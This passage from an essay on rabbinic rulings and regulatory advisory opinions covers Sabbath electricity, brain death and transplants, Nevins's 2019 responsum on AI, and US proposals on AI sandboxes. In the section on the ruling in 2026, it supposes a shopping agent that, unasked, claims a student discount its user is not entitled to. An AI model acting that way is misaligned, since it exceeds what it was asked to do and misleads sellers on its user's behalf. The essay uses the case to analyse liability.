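| Theory | Does it cover the lamp? | Level of prohibition |
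|---|---|---|
| A glowing filament is fire | No, because an LED has no filament | None |
| Closing a circuit is building (Karelitz) | Probably, though the lamp soon turns itself off | Biblical |
| Current creates something new (Schmelkes) | Yes | Rabbinic |
| Only custom forbids it (Auerbach) | Unclear, since the custom grew up around switches that people operate deliberately | Custom |
| No general ban on circuits (Nevins) | The light is allowed, but a sensor that stores a record of her movements may be "writing" | None for the light, possibly biblical for the record |

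Rabbis disagree even about the first row. Avram Reisner, who voted against Nevins's responsum, argued that making light is one of the purposes of fire, so the biblical ban covers LEDs however they work. Dror Fixler, an Orthodox rabbi at Bar-Ilan University's engineering faculty, found no prohibition in making light with an LED. He would still ban LEDs, because people use them in consumer electronics and they would bring weekday activity into the Sabbath.

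Whether the resident really "turned on" the lamp is a separate question, and rabbis have debated a similar one about refrigerators. Opening the door lets in warm air, so the motor starts sooner. Many decisors allowed people to open it only while the motor was already running. Auerbach was more lenient, arguing that the person starts the motor only indirectly, through the thermostat, and has no wish to start it. If this were forbidden, he argued, people could not open a window near a refrigerator either. He thought that even Karelitz would agree, because the motor would have started anyway and soon stops by itself. Rabbi Yaakov Breisch objected that nobody may regularly rely on indirect causes. Auerbach replied that this was true only of people who want the result. American practice has followed the lenient view.

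The lamp is a harder case than the refrigerator. It would have stayed dark without the resident, it lights every time she comes, and she can see the steps by it. Halakhah treats a side effect more strictly if it is certain to follow, and more strictly still if the person benefits from it. Setting off the lamp on a dark staircase is therefore more serious than setting it off in a bright lobby. In the lobby, most authorities would reduce Karelitz's biblical offence to a rabbinic one. On Schmelkes's theory, the offence is already only rabbinic, so a decisor has more room to be lenient.

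Some manufacturers have tried to build the indirectness into the switch itself. Nevins describes devices with a buffer, where the user moves a switch to a position where it is likely to take effect soon. A scooter built this way responds to its accelerator after a delay. Dozens of Orthodox rabbis have endorsed a light switch that its makers promote with the slogan "Control Electricity on Shabbos!"

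According to Broyde and Jachter, the usual rule permits indirect action only to prevent a great financial loss. Auerbach relaxed it for rabbinic prohibitions, but his reply to Breisch seems to count against a household light switch, because someone who presses it every Friday night plainly wants the light. A defender could cite Auerbach's other argument, that current without heat breaks no law, but then, as Nevins observes, the buffer is unnecessary.

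### Feinstein on heart transplants

Before the 1960s, the heart and the brain stopped working within a short time of each other, so it rarely mattered which of them defined death. Ventilators changed this because they could keep a patient's heart beating long after the brain had stopped working. Surgeons could then transplant the heart, but only if they did not have to wait for it to stop.

The main Talmudic source concerns a building that collapses on the Sabbath (Yoma 85a). Rescuers may dig for a buried person but must stop if he is dead. Opinions differ on how much of him they must uncover to find out. One is that they check as far as the nose, and another, in a common version of the text, is that they check the heart. Rav Pappa adds that if they reach the head first, everyone agrees that the nose is enough, because Genesis speaks of the breath of life in the nostrils. The passage explains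 what rescuers should look for but leaves open whether breathing is what life consists of or only the easiest sign of it.

Moshe Feinstein, the leading authority on Jewish law in American Orthodoxy, ruled on heart transplants on July 15, 1968, when surgeons had only just begun to perform them. He called the operation "absolutely the murder of two individuals" (translated in Reifman 2022, *Vital Organ Donation & Determination of Death*). In his view, the surgeons killed both the donor, who was still alive, and the recipient, who might have lived for years with his own diseased heart. Most recipients at that time died within hours or days.

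Responsa normally give reasons, but here Feinstein withheld the proofs. He explained that if he set them out, people would conclude that the matter needed proving. Someone would challenge a proof, and others would then say that the rabbis were divided and take the lenient view. He asked for the ruling to be publicised in exactly his words, and he discussed his correspondent's arguments separately. Withholding the proofs was a sensible way to stop an operation that was killing people, but it made the ruling harder to apply once the facts changed. His point about the recipient depended on survival rates, and his point about the donor depended on a definition of death that the public text did not explain.

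In August 1970 he wrote that a patient whose brain has stopped working is alive as long as he breathes, because neither the Talmud nor later authorities look for signs of life in the brain. He also refused to declare dead a patient who had stopped breathing but whose heart still showed electrical activity.

His responsum of May 1976 dealt with ventilators. He wrote that air pumped by a machine does not make a dead person alive, but that doctors may not disconnect an unresponsive patient, in case he is living. When the machine stops because its oxygen has run out, they should wait about fifteen minutes before reconnecting it and see whether he breathes. For accident victims, who might recover their breathing after a time on the machine, he also required a test in which doctors injected a radioactive substance and watched whether it reached the brain. If it did not, he wrote, the brain had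 decomposed and it was "as if the head was forcibly severed from the body". Only then could they declare the patient dead, on the ground that he was not breathing by himself.

### The quarrel over what he meant

The comparison with a severed head alludes to a rule in the Mishnah, the early legal collection on which the Talmud comments. A decapitated animal is dead even if it still twitches, as a lizard's tail does after it has come off. If Feinstein meant that a destroyed brain is equivalent to decapitation, a heartbeat is no more a sign of life than that twitching, and surgeons may remove the heart. But he may have meant the test as an extra precaution for accident victims, in which case his 1970 letter about the heart would still apply. The 1976 responsum does not mention checking the heart.

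Moshe Tendler, a biologist and rabbi, had strong grounds for claiming to know Feinstein's view, because he was Feinstein's son-in-law and had received the 1976 responsum. In Sefaria's *Care of the Critically Ill*, he insists that Feinstein accepted brain death without reservation, and that nobody challenged this account while Feinstein was alive. He cites a letter Feinstein wrote in late 1984 to Elliot Bondi, a lung specialist, which counts a patient who cannot breathe independently as dead even if his heart keeps beating for days. According to the organisation that distributes the *Letter to Dr. Elliot Bondi*, Feinstein dictated it in Yiddish to a member of Tendler's family, who translated it into Hebrew, and Feinstein then checked and signed the typed text.

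Feinstein's son supported Tendler, and so did Shabtai Rappaport, who edited the 1976 responsum. Rappaport argued in an interview with the Halachic Organ Donor Society that the question only made sense for a patient whose heart was beating, since without a heartbeat the body would decay on the ventilator. His argument is good, and together with the letter it makes Tendler's reading the more likely one. But *The Brain Death Wars*, in Jewish Ideas Daily, reports that Feinstein's disciples and interpreters still fought bitterly over his position.

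A decisor could also reject brain death regardless of Feinstein's view. Bleich (1989), in *Of Cerebral, Respiratory and Cardiac Death*, argues that doctors can describe the state of a body but cannot decide when the duties owed to a living person end. He also rejects the comparison with decapitation, because much of the brain tissue is still there when doctors diagnose brain death, and halakhah distinguishes an organ that has failed from one that is missing. For example, an animal whose liver doesn't work is kosher, while an animal without a liver is not. Bleich adds that blood-flow tests could miss circulation in the brain stem, which controls automatic breathing.

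Bleich also attacked the view that breathing alone decides the matter. By that standard, he wrote, a fully conscious polio patient in an iron lung would be dead. Tendler answered that a heartbeat standard would likewise count a patient with a pacemaker as dead. In his view, the test depends on why a person cannot breathe, and the polio patient has a working brain. This answers Bleich's example, but it moves the definition of death from breath at the nostrils, the test in the Talmud, to the brain, which the Talmudic passage does not mention.

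Auerbach, who had argued confidently about circuits, changed his position on brain death several times. In the summer of 1991 he called removing an organ from a brain-dead patient murder. By the end of the year, after a long letter from Tendler, he was willing to compare the patient to someone decapitated, if doctors confirmed that no blood reached the brain and if an experiment showed that a decapitated sheep could continue a pregnancy on a ventilator. He later suggested disconnecting the ventilator and waiting until the heart had stopped for thirty seconds. In 1994 he doubted even this, because he had learned that the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, could outlive the brain stem. Tendler, whose partisan account this is, blames Auerbach's medical adviser. Even so, the account shows how much a ruling on a new technology can depend on who explains it to the decisor.

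### From a rabbinic decision to a statute

Israel's Ministry of Health asked the Chief Rabbinate for its position on heart transplants, and the rabbinate appointed a committee of rabbis and physicians. The Chief Rabbinate Council adopted the committee's recommendations unanimously on November 3, 1986. *Heart Transplants in Israel* (Chief Rabbinate Council of Israel, 1986) begins with the earlier rulings that the operation was murder and explains what had changed. About 80 per cent of recipients now survived at least a year, and doctors could reliably establish that breathing had stopped permanently. The council also had evidence that Feinstein himself had recently permitted a transplant in the United States. According to an editor's note, Yitzhak Weiss, the rabbi to whom Feinstein had addressed his 1968 responsum, had since supported a patient raising money for a heart transplant abroad.

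The council kept the traditional criterion, the end of breathing, and treated the death of the brain stem as proof that breathing would never return. Its permission covered one hospital, Hadassah in Jerusalem, and only donors who were accident victims. It added conditions:

- Doctors had to add an objective test, which plays sounds into the patient's ear and records whether the brain stem responds.
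- The team that established death had to include a representative from a list drawn up by the rabbinate.
- The donor or the family had to consent in writing beforehand.
- The ministry had to issue regulations and set up a committee to review every transplant.

The council held that heart transplants remained forbidden until the ministry accepted these terms. The ruling is close in form to a regulator's conditional letter, with a named applicant, stated facts and continuing supervision.

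Two American bioethicists, Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody, criticised the reasoning in 1993. The blood of these patients still circulates and parts of their brains still work, and Halevy and Brody found no general definition of death that would justify treating the loss of breathing alone as death. But they allowed that the rabbinate could ground its criterion in a legal tradition it already accepted. That criterion would be hard to defend to someone outside the tradition.

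Israel's parliament passed laws on brain-respiratory death and organ transplants on March 24, 2008. *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* explains that hospital committees had determined brain death until then, while controversy delayed a binding law. The brain-death law recognises death by either the irreversible loss of brain function and independent breathing or the failure of heart and breathing. It makes some allowance for families who accept only the second criterion.

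This settled the legal definition, but applying it was difficult. The law required doctors to train before they could determine brain death, and *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* reports that the number qualified to do so fell from 210 to 102. Some hospitals also lacked the equipment for the tests. Doctors declared fewer brain deaths in the following years, or declared them too late to use the organs.

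### The American rabbis take no position

In the United States, rabbinic opinion moved towards doubt about brain-stem death. In *Brain-Stem Death and Organ Donation*, Angel recalls asking Tendler in the early 1990s to draw up a form for medical decisions. Angel was then president of the Rabbinical Council of America, the main association of Modern Orthodox rabbis. In his work for the council, Tendler accepted brain-stem death as death and encouraged organ donation.

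In 2010 a committee of the same council sent its roughly 1,000 members a 110-page study. Several rabbis quoted in The Jewish Star's *Is brain death enough* said it leaned heavily towards the stricter opinion. Tendler called the study "an act of anti-Semitism" because he feared that hospitals would refuse transplants to Orthodox Jews who would not donate, according to The Forward's *May Brain-Dead Jews Donate Organs for Transplant?* In The Forward's *Orthodox Rabbinic Group Seeks To Clarify Stance on Organ Donation*, a physician on Columbia University Medical Center's ethics committee said that someone may believe removing a heart is murder, but that it is "morally repugnant" for that person then to accept one.

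The council responded in *Brain Stem Death and Jewish Law* (2011) that it had no official position and had meant the study only to inform. It named authorities on each side and left each rabbi to decide by his own study, consultation and conscience.

*The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* (Loike, Flaum and Kadish, 2026) still describes opinion as divided, with the Israeli rabbinate and Avraham Steinberg, an authority on medical halakhah, on one side and Bleich and Mordechai Willig on the other. It discusses a pregnant nurse whom doctors in Georgia declared brain-dead in February 2025. The hospital kept her body functioning until surgeons delivered her son in June. Because the law is unsettled, the article analyses her case twice, once assuming that she had died in February and once assuming that she had not. Opinion may be less evenly divided in Israel. Muskat, a rabbi who blogs for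 The Times of Israel, reports a colleague's view that virtually all leading religious Zionist decisors accept brain death, though this is hearsay.

### Why one dispute was easier to live with

For most of the last century, anyone asking an Orthodox rabbi whether they may use an ordinary light switch on the Sabbath has been able to predict that the answer will be no. Rabbis never had to settle the reasons, because a person who leaves the switch alone complies with every theory. Abstaining is usually only an inconvenience, and people can set timers before the Sabbath begins. The burden is heavier for frail and disabled people, which is one reason Nevins reopened the question. The agreement is a poor guide to devices such as the sensor, because it is a habit about switches rather than a principle that people could extend.

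No such cautious course exists for transplants. Taking the heart kills the donor if he is still alive, but if he is already dead and the heart is refused, the recipient may die. In 1986, about four patients a month whose only hope was a heart transplant were dying at Hadassah. Feinstein answered within months of the first operations, but the Israeli rabbinate took another eighteen years to permit them, and even a unanimous council could not bind Jews who followed Bleich. Families had to decide while the patient lay on a ventilator, and the answer depended on which rabbi they asked. The decision also affected hospitals and recipients who had never accepted any rabbi's authority.

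Feinstein seems to have recognized that agreement might not be reached. In a letter on an American bill to define death, published posthumously in *Responsa* (1995), he set out the criteria he wanted and supported a religious exemption in case the legislators rejected them. An exemption protects a family that wants to wait but does not help a patient who needs the heart.

When regulators leave a question open, the harm from waiting also varies by case. The maker of the voice agent for futures customers can satisfy every reading of the registration rule by not launching, and the main loss is its own. If a hospital is unsure whether it may use a diagnostic system, waiting can harm patients if the system would find cancers that its doctors miss.

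## A rabbinic ruling on AI: the Conservative movement's responsum of 2019

Daniel Nevins, who argued in 2012 against a general ban on electric circuits, also wrote the Conservative movement's ruling on AI. The movement's law committee approved it on June 19, 2019, with 18 votes in favour and none against. Halakhic authorities had hardly discussed the subject before then. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asks three questions:

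1. Are Jews liable for the halakhic consequences of what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath?
2. Should engineers build ethical principles from halakhah into autonomous systems for transport, medicine and war, and may such systems make life-or-death decisions?
3. Could a robot perform a commandment, and could anyone treat it as a person, or even as a Jew?

Nevins does not name an asker or a particular machine. In that respect, his paper is closer to an agency's general guidance than to a letter about one product.

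### Can a courtyard steal?

Nevins starts from the Talmudic law of agency to decide who is responsible for what a machine does. Its basic rule is that a person's agent counts as the person himself. The rabbis inferred this from Exodus, which tells the whole community to slaughter the Passover lamb. Only one member of a group does the slaughtering, so they reasoned that his act counts for everyone.

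The rule doesn't apply to wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal an ox, the thief can't plead that he was following orders, because God's command outranks the sender's. Only the thief is liable, though the sender is morally at fault.

The rule that agents answer for their own wrongs causes trouble when the "agent" is a thing. Halakhah lets people acquire ownerless property that lands in their courtyard, as if the courtyard had picked it up for them. If the property belongs to somebody else and the courtyard counts as an agent, the rule would clear the courtyard's owner and nobody would pay. Two sages in Bava Metzia 10b explain why the courtyard's owner is still liable.

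Ravina held that a sender escapes liability only if the law also binds the agent. No law binds a courtyard, so its owner is liable. The Talmud objects that a wife or a slave, who controlled no money at that time, could not pay the fine for theft either. It answers that the law does bind them, and they will owe the fine once divorced or freed. Rav Sama held instead that a sender escapes liability only if the agent could have refused, and a courtyard cannot refuse what people put in it.

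Nevins applies both tests to AI. A self-driving car has no legal obligations and cannot refuse an order within its operating limits. Punishing it for "murdering" a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat, so liability stays with a person.

Nevins reads the Talmud as reconciling the two explanations, but they can give different results. The Torah forbids a priest to marry a divorcee, and in the Talmud's example, a priest sends an ordinary Jew to betroth one for him. The ordinary Jew can refuse, but the prohibition does not apply to him. The last row of the table extends the two tests to present-day AI.

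| Who or what does the wrong | Does the law bind it? | Can it refuse? | Liable under Ravina's test | Liable under Rav Sama's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man sent to steal | Yes | Yes | The thief | The thief |
| A courtyard | No | No | Its owner | Its owner |
| An ordinary Jew sent by a priest | No | Yes | The priest | Not the priest |
| An AI agent that declines some requests | No | Arguably | The user | Perhaps nobody |

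AI systems now decline many requests because their developers train them to. It is doubtful that Rav Sama would have called a trained refusal a choice, since it may be more like a lock on the courtyard gate. If he had, his test would release the user and leave the blame with a machine that owns nothing. Ravina's test avoids this result because it allows someone whom the law does not bind to be an agent even for a transgression. Isserles adopted this test in a gloss on the *Shulhan Arukh* that Nevins quotes in a footnote.

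Nevins's conclusion has lasted better than his description of the technology. He wrote that machines usually follow predetermined "if … then" rules. This was already a poor description of the neural networks discussed in his introduction, which may have 150 layers and which people cannot follow.

The courtyard also has one obvious owner, while a car has a designer, a manufacturer, a seller and a passenger. Nevins would assign liability to whoever is most responsible for the particular action, and he expects some form of shared liability. American regulators have instead asked whether the software itself counts as the driver. Nevins also discusses two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, who argued in 2018 that the passenger should not pay for accidents he could not have foreseen. They compared the car to a loaded donkey that walks by itself, rather than to an ox under the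 plough.

Nevins admired their analysis but worried about the consequences of such arguments. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, an Israeli rabbi who feared that a clever thief could commit a perfect robbery by using machines that acted too indirectly for him to be liable under the law of damages. Lichtenstein wanted the leading authorities to close this gap. Nevins's paper does not close it, because none of the rulings at its end settles who pays for damage.

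### The three rulings

The first ruling covers only the Sabbath and festivals, when a Jew should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work except because of illness or frailty, a threat to human dignity, or the need to fulfil a commandment that day. A Jew may arrange the work beforehand if it does not spoil the experience of the day. Nevins reasons that a machine that cannot refuse is like a tool in the user's hand, which would make the request a serious offence. But the machine also works out for itself how to do the task, so the user's role in the result is partly indirect. He therefore treats a spoken request like asking a non-Jew to do the work, which only rabbinic law forbids. But he classes typing the request as writing, which is a biblical offence.

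Under the second ruling, only humans may make life-or-death decisions, and they must authorise any lethal action by an AI system. The body of the paper allows an exception when the delay in consulting a human would itself endanger life. It also sets out a procedure for self-driving cars in accidents. The car should first try to avoid danger to everyone, then sacrifice property to save lives, and protect its own passengers if a death is unavoidable.

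This last step comes from a Talmudic case about two travellers in the desert with enough water for one. Rabbi Akiva ruled that the owner of the water may drink it, because his own life comes first. Another passage forbids killing someone to save oneself, and Nevins reconciles the two by distinguishing between saving oneself in a way that puts others at risk and actively killing someone. The analogy is strained, because running into a pedestrian is more active than withholding water.

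Under the third ruling, machines may help with commandments, for instance by carrying a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, but they do not become persons or Jews. Nevins draws on Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi born in 1660 whose ancestor had reputedly made a golem, an artificial man. Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count towards the ten people needed for certain prayers. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira turned such a creature back to dust when it failed to answer him, and Ashkenazi reasoned that he would hardly have done so if it had been of any use in prayer.

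### Six votes are enough

The law committee has twenty-five voting rabbis. According to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards*, the committee takes questions from the movement's rabbis and institutions, and individual members draft the answers. Subcommittees discuss each draft, and the full committee usually hears it at two meetings. A paper needs only six votes to become an official position of the movement. Nevins's paper received eighteen, including his own. Members may attach concurring or dissenting opinions, which have no official status. Pamela Barmash voted for Nevins's paper and wrote a concurrence on its treatment of the Sabbath.

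A local rabbi must consider the committee's positions but may decide otherwise as conditions require, even when the committee was unanimous. Tucker explains in *Defense of the CJLS* (the committee's initials) that only the convention of the whole Rabbinical Assembly can enact a standard that binds every member.

Because the threshold is so low, the committee can approve papers that contradict each other. In 2006 it adopted three conflicting answers on homosexuality in a single day, as Lando reported in *Conservatives approve gay rulings*. One, by Joel Roth, upheld the ban on ordaining gay rabbis. Another, by Nevins and two colleagues, allowed ordination and same-sex ceremonies. Those two papers each received 13 votes, according to The Forward's *Conservative Panel Votes To Permit Gay Rabbis*, so at least one of the 25 members must have voted for both. The third paper, which recommended therapy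 to change sexual orientation, passed with exactly six.

Two further papers failed with seven votes each. JTA's *What the Conservative Rulings on Homosexuality Really Mean* explains that the committee had classed them as *takanot*, which require an absolute majority. The low threshold therefore doesn't apply to every paper, though somebody has to decide which ones are *takanot*. Four members resigned in protest that day. A congregation's practice then depended on which paper its rabbi chose to follow. Six members could similarly approve a paper on AI that contradicts Nevins's, and both would be official.

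### The ruling in 2026

Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent on Thursday to buy theatre tickets that go on sale on Saturday morning. Under the first ruling she may do this because she arranged it in advance. But if the agent prompts her on Saturday to say whether balcony seats will do, she may not type an answer, and she should not speak one either, because theatre tickets are not among the exceptions. She therefore has to give the agent wide discretion beforehand.

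Suppose the agent uses that discretion to claim a student discount she is not entitled to. The exchange between Ravina and Rav Sama is less helpful in this case, because it concerns wrongs that an agent is sent to commit, and she sent the agent only to buy tickets. The law about animals fits better. An owner pays half the damage when a previously harmless ox gores another, and all of it if the ox has a record of goring. Nevins asks whether this distinction should apply to AI, but does not answer. Someone would also have to decide whether an agent keeps its record after a software update.

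The second ruling has become harder to follow. In 2019 most self-driving cars on public roads had a human ready to take over, but driverless taxis now carry passengers, and no human can authorise a swerve in the half-second available. A rabbi would have to rely on the exception in the body of the paper.

The golem's silence has also lost its force as an argument now that machines talk fluently. In *Thinking about AI* (New Jersey Jewish News, 2023), Nevins said that large language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. But he had already allowed in 2019 that machines might generate speech, and he based his conclusion on their inability to feel responsibility, fear or love. *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, in The Jewish Chronicle, reports a later lecture in which he still distinguished humans from machines by embodied experience such as shame,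 joy and pain. Better software does not by itself refute this, although claims about what machines feel are hard to test.

### Later rulings on AI

The committee does not seem to have returned to the subject. The Rabbinical Assembly's list of papers on civil law (*Hoshen Mishpat*) has only two entries on AI, Nevins's paper and Barmash's concurrence. None of the Assembly's twenty most recent papers on all subjects, from 2025 and 2026, is about AI, though one is about cultured chicken.

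Reform rabbis answered a narrower question in 2024. Feivel Strauss, a rabbi in Palm Beach, had used AI to write poems for services and asked whether he could take credit for them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, the responsa committee of the Central Conference of American Rabbis told him to disclose the AI's part. It compared him to a homeowner who hires a contractor and then says "I built this house." Without that disclosure, his congregation would think he had written the poems himself, and halakhah forbids creating that kind of false impression.

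The CCAR committee does not cite Nevins. He treats AI as a tool, while the committee treats it as the contractor. These comparisons need not conflict, because Nevins was deciding who bears liability and the committee was deciding what listeners would assume. Nevins and the committee agree about responsibility. The committee quotes advice from the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, whose work Nevins also cites, that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility.

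Orthodox Jews have no national committee that votes on responsa, so there is no official list of them. Much of their recent debate has been about whether to use AI for study at all. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, released an AI app for Torah study in March 2026 and told users not to rely on it for practical rulings. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* reports that Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, wondered what purpose the app served given that warning, and said that AI should not resolve rabbinic debates.

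### Broyde's test of ChatGPT

Michael Broyde, co-author of the 1991 survey on electricity, tested how well AI could handle such a debate. He is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinic court. In *AI and Jewish Law*, he describes choosing a question whose answer ChatGPT 4.0 could not simply look up, because almost nobody had written on it. The question was whether a *kohen*, a descendant of the Temple priests, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to a man. Broyde's own article had concluded that halakhah permits it, and that rabbis could forbid it only as an exceptional measure.

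In 2023 Broyde gave the model the sources from his article, had it translate them, and asked for about 500 words. None of the sources mentioned same-sex marriage. The model wrote that they let most sinners give the blessing, but make exceptions for someone who publicly violates the Sabbath and for sins specific to priests, such as marrying a woman forbidden to them. It added that halakhah treats sex between men as a serious sin but does not change the sinner's status because of it, so the priest "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing. Broyde considered this the core of the right argument. He preferred the model's second attempt, which included the point that the ban applies to all Jewish men, not only priests, and he thought a longer essay was weaker. When he asked for the strongest opposing case, the model added *marit ayin*, the concern that a permitted act may look like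 a forbidden one. This concept was not in his sources, and the model used the term loosely, much as laypeople do.

His colleague Paul Wolpe then asked the same question from another account without supplying sources. Broyde called that answer "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". The sources clearly made a large difference, but Broyde had selected them. Steven Weiner, a friend of his, objected that selecting them was much of the work and that the rest was closer to reading comprehension. Isserles's hardest step had likewise been seeing that a case about a mill in an alley was relevant to one about a price cut. The test also covered only one question, and the examiner had already reached his own answer. Current models are much stronger and can search large collections themselves, so someone could now repeat the test without choosing the sources.

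Broyde concludes that whether a machine can rule depends on what a ruling is. If ruling means applying settled rules to clear facts, AI will eventually manage it, but he thinks in practice it means more. He follows David Cohen, an Orthodox rabbi, who holds that a decisor must take religious responsibility for the answer and make it right for the person asking. In a time of need, this may mean relying on a minority opinion, so the decisor has to understand the asker as well as the books. Broyde adds that completely new questions require creative readings of the Talmud, and that nobody knows whether AI will produce such readings.

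Gil Student, another Orthodox rabbi, objects that only someone bound by the commandments can issue a ruling. Broyde is less troubled by this. Baking matzah requires a religious intention, and when a machine does the baking, rabbis attribute the intention to its operator. He thinks they could treat a machine's ruling the same way, though somebody would have to be willing to act as the operator. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) draws on Nevins's passage on the courtyard to argue, similarly, that rabbis must help train any chatbot that gives halakhic guidance and that a human must bear responsibility for its advice.

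## Proposals for advisory rulings on AI, and the record of older schemes

Nevins's responsum on AI does not name a questioner, whereas American regulators know who wants answers from them. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a notice in the Federal Register asking the public to identify federal rules that hinder AI, and it received 793 comments.

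OSTP distinguished between two kinds of problem rules. Some clearly cover an AI product but assume that a human does the work, for instance by requiring human supervision. For these it suggested waivers, exemptions and pilot programmes. For rules that may or may not cover the product, it suggested guidance, interpretive rules and clearer enforcement priorities. Advisory opinions can help with this second kind of rule, but they do little about a rule that is clear and inconvenient.

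### What businesses asked for

TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, made the most explicit request for advisory opinions in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked agencies to regularly publish "enforcement priority statements, interpretive guidance, and advisory opinions" on how their existing powers apply to AI. It complained that the FTC had settled cases about facial recognition and consumer scoring without telling other firms how to stay within the law. It also wanted the Food and Drug Administration to explain when an update to a medical AI model requires a new submission.

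In its reply, TechNet objected that agencies rely on nonbinding statements, which leave firms unsure about enforcement, but most advisory opinions are nonbinding too. TechNet seems to want answers that bind the agency but not the firm.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example well suited to an advisory opinion. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, under rules written with the expectation that a person will review and file each report. According to the Chamber, no rule clearly permits or forbids a fully automated report. A bank could describe its system and ask whether the rules permit it, but the Chamber asked for interpretive guidance or a formal rule.

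Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, preferred a broader instrument. Where it is unclear whether or how a statute applies to AI, they want agencies to announce what conduct they will and won't pursue. They would add safe harbours, which are promises not to act against firms that follow specified practices. This amounts to a no-action letter for a whole industry. They argue that a rule is hard to undo, so a regulator who waits can still write a better one after seeing what goes wrong. An individual letter has some of the same advantage, because it commits the agency on only one product.

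### Waivers and sandboxes

Several of the same groups also want sandboxes, programmes that let firms test products for a limited time under relaxed rules. TechNet supports a federal sandbox, as does the think tank TechFreedom in *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*.

A sandbox exempts a firm from a rule without settling what the rule means. Suppose the futures regulator excused the maker of the voice agent from registration for two years. The firm could trade, and the regulator could watch how customers fared. But afterwards nobody would know whether "anyone" in the registration rule covers software, and a rival outside the programme would have learned nothing about its own duties.

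Texas has a scheme of this kind. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes a sandbox in which a firm may test an AI system for up to 36 months while the state waives or suspends certain laws. Neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a participant for breaking a waived law during the test. The state can't waive the bill's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI systems designed to encourage suicide. Participants report every quarter on performance, risks and consumer feedback, so the state should at least learn something it can use in a later rule.

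Waivers are not always quicker than interpretation. Fruits and colleagues recount that General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car. The road safety regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment and had not decided when the company withdrew the application in 2020. Waivers for drone flights take the aviation regulator about 90 days on average.

### How Texas dropped its advisory opinions

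Texas also nearly created an official source of advisory opinions on AI. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Council, whose powers shrank over several versions of his bill.

| Version | Who could ask for an opinion | What the council could issue |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | State agencies | Advisory opinions, including on whether AI systems comply with Texas law |
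| H.B. 1709 | State agencies | Advisory opinions on the state's own use of AI |
| H.B. 149, as introduced | Nobody | Reports to the legislature on the state's use of AI |
| H.B. 149, as enacted | Nobody | Reports to the legislature on AI systems in Texas |

Capriglione's early draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, listed issuing advisory opinions on "the ethical and legal use of AI" as the first purpose of the proposed AI council. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* kept a narrower version of this power. That bill never got out of committee, according to *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, and Capriglione replaced it in March 2025 with a much weaker one. The replacement, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, changed the section on "advisory opinions" to one on "advisory reports". The law in force since January 2026, the Texas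 Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, also forbids the council to adopt rules or issue binding guidance.

Legislators probably dropped the opinions along with the rest of an ambitious bill, and may not have objected to them in particular. But the express limit on guidance suggests that someone worried about a council making law through advisory letters. Even the early draft gave private firms no right to request an opinion, so the maker of a hiring tool would have had to persuade a state agency to ask on its behalf.

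A Texas firm instead gets a warning. In the version of the bill that the Senate analysts summarised in April 2025, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and may not sue if the firm fixes the violation in that time. This protects a firm that guesses wrong, but the firm learns the official view only after launching.

### The route that already exists

The FTC has accepted questions from firms about consumer protection and competition law for decades, so firms don't need a new statute to ask them. Under *Advisory Opinions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the commissioners will, where practicable, consider questions that are novel or of significant public interest. A question about a widely used AI product could plausibly be both.

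A firm seeking an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes in writing what it proposes to do and every fact it believes to be material. It should also name the companies involved, because the Code of Federal Regulations allows the FTC to leave letters about unnamed companies unanswered. If the question does not warrant an opinion from the commissioners, the staff may answer it. The FTC then puts the request and the reply on the public record, except for anything it must keep confidential. The rules set no deadline for the reply.

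The FTC ordinarily considers a request inappropriate if it could reach an informed opinion only after extensive investigation or testing, and this limit matters a great deal for AI. Its lawyers could decide whether a registration rule covers software without investigating. But whether a voice agent misleads elderly customers depends on what it tells people over thousands of calls, so the staff would have to test the agent or take the firm's word.

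The FTC lists 387 staff opinions, including letters on mercury labels for light bulbs, marking replica collectibles with the word "Copy", and whether a brand of recyclable bedding falls under the textile labelling law. None appears to be about AI, although a letter may discuss technologies that its title doesn't mention.

If firms have not asked about AI, one likely reason is that a published request shows rivals what a firm is planning. An unfavourable answer is also worse than no answer for a firm that would otherwise have gone ahead, and asking draws official attention. According to the FTC's *Informal Advisory Opinion Request and Response Files*, the agency keeps formal requests in the same system of records as its investigations. This may be only a filing decision, but a cautious lawyer would notice it.

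Firms have instead learned the FTC's views on AI mainly from its enforcement cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the case of Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool helped users deceive consumers, and Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under a new administration, the FTC set the order aside. It held that the complaint had not described a violation, because Rytr had not written deceptive material itself and had no reason to know that users would.

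If Rytr had asked for an advisory opinion before launching its review feature, the answer would probably have depended on the year, even though the statute did not change. The protection for good-faith reliance would have mattered more to Rytr than the opinion's reasoning, because the next set of commissioners could reject it.

### The case against ruling by letter

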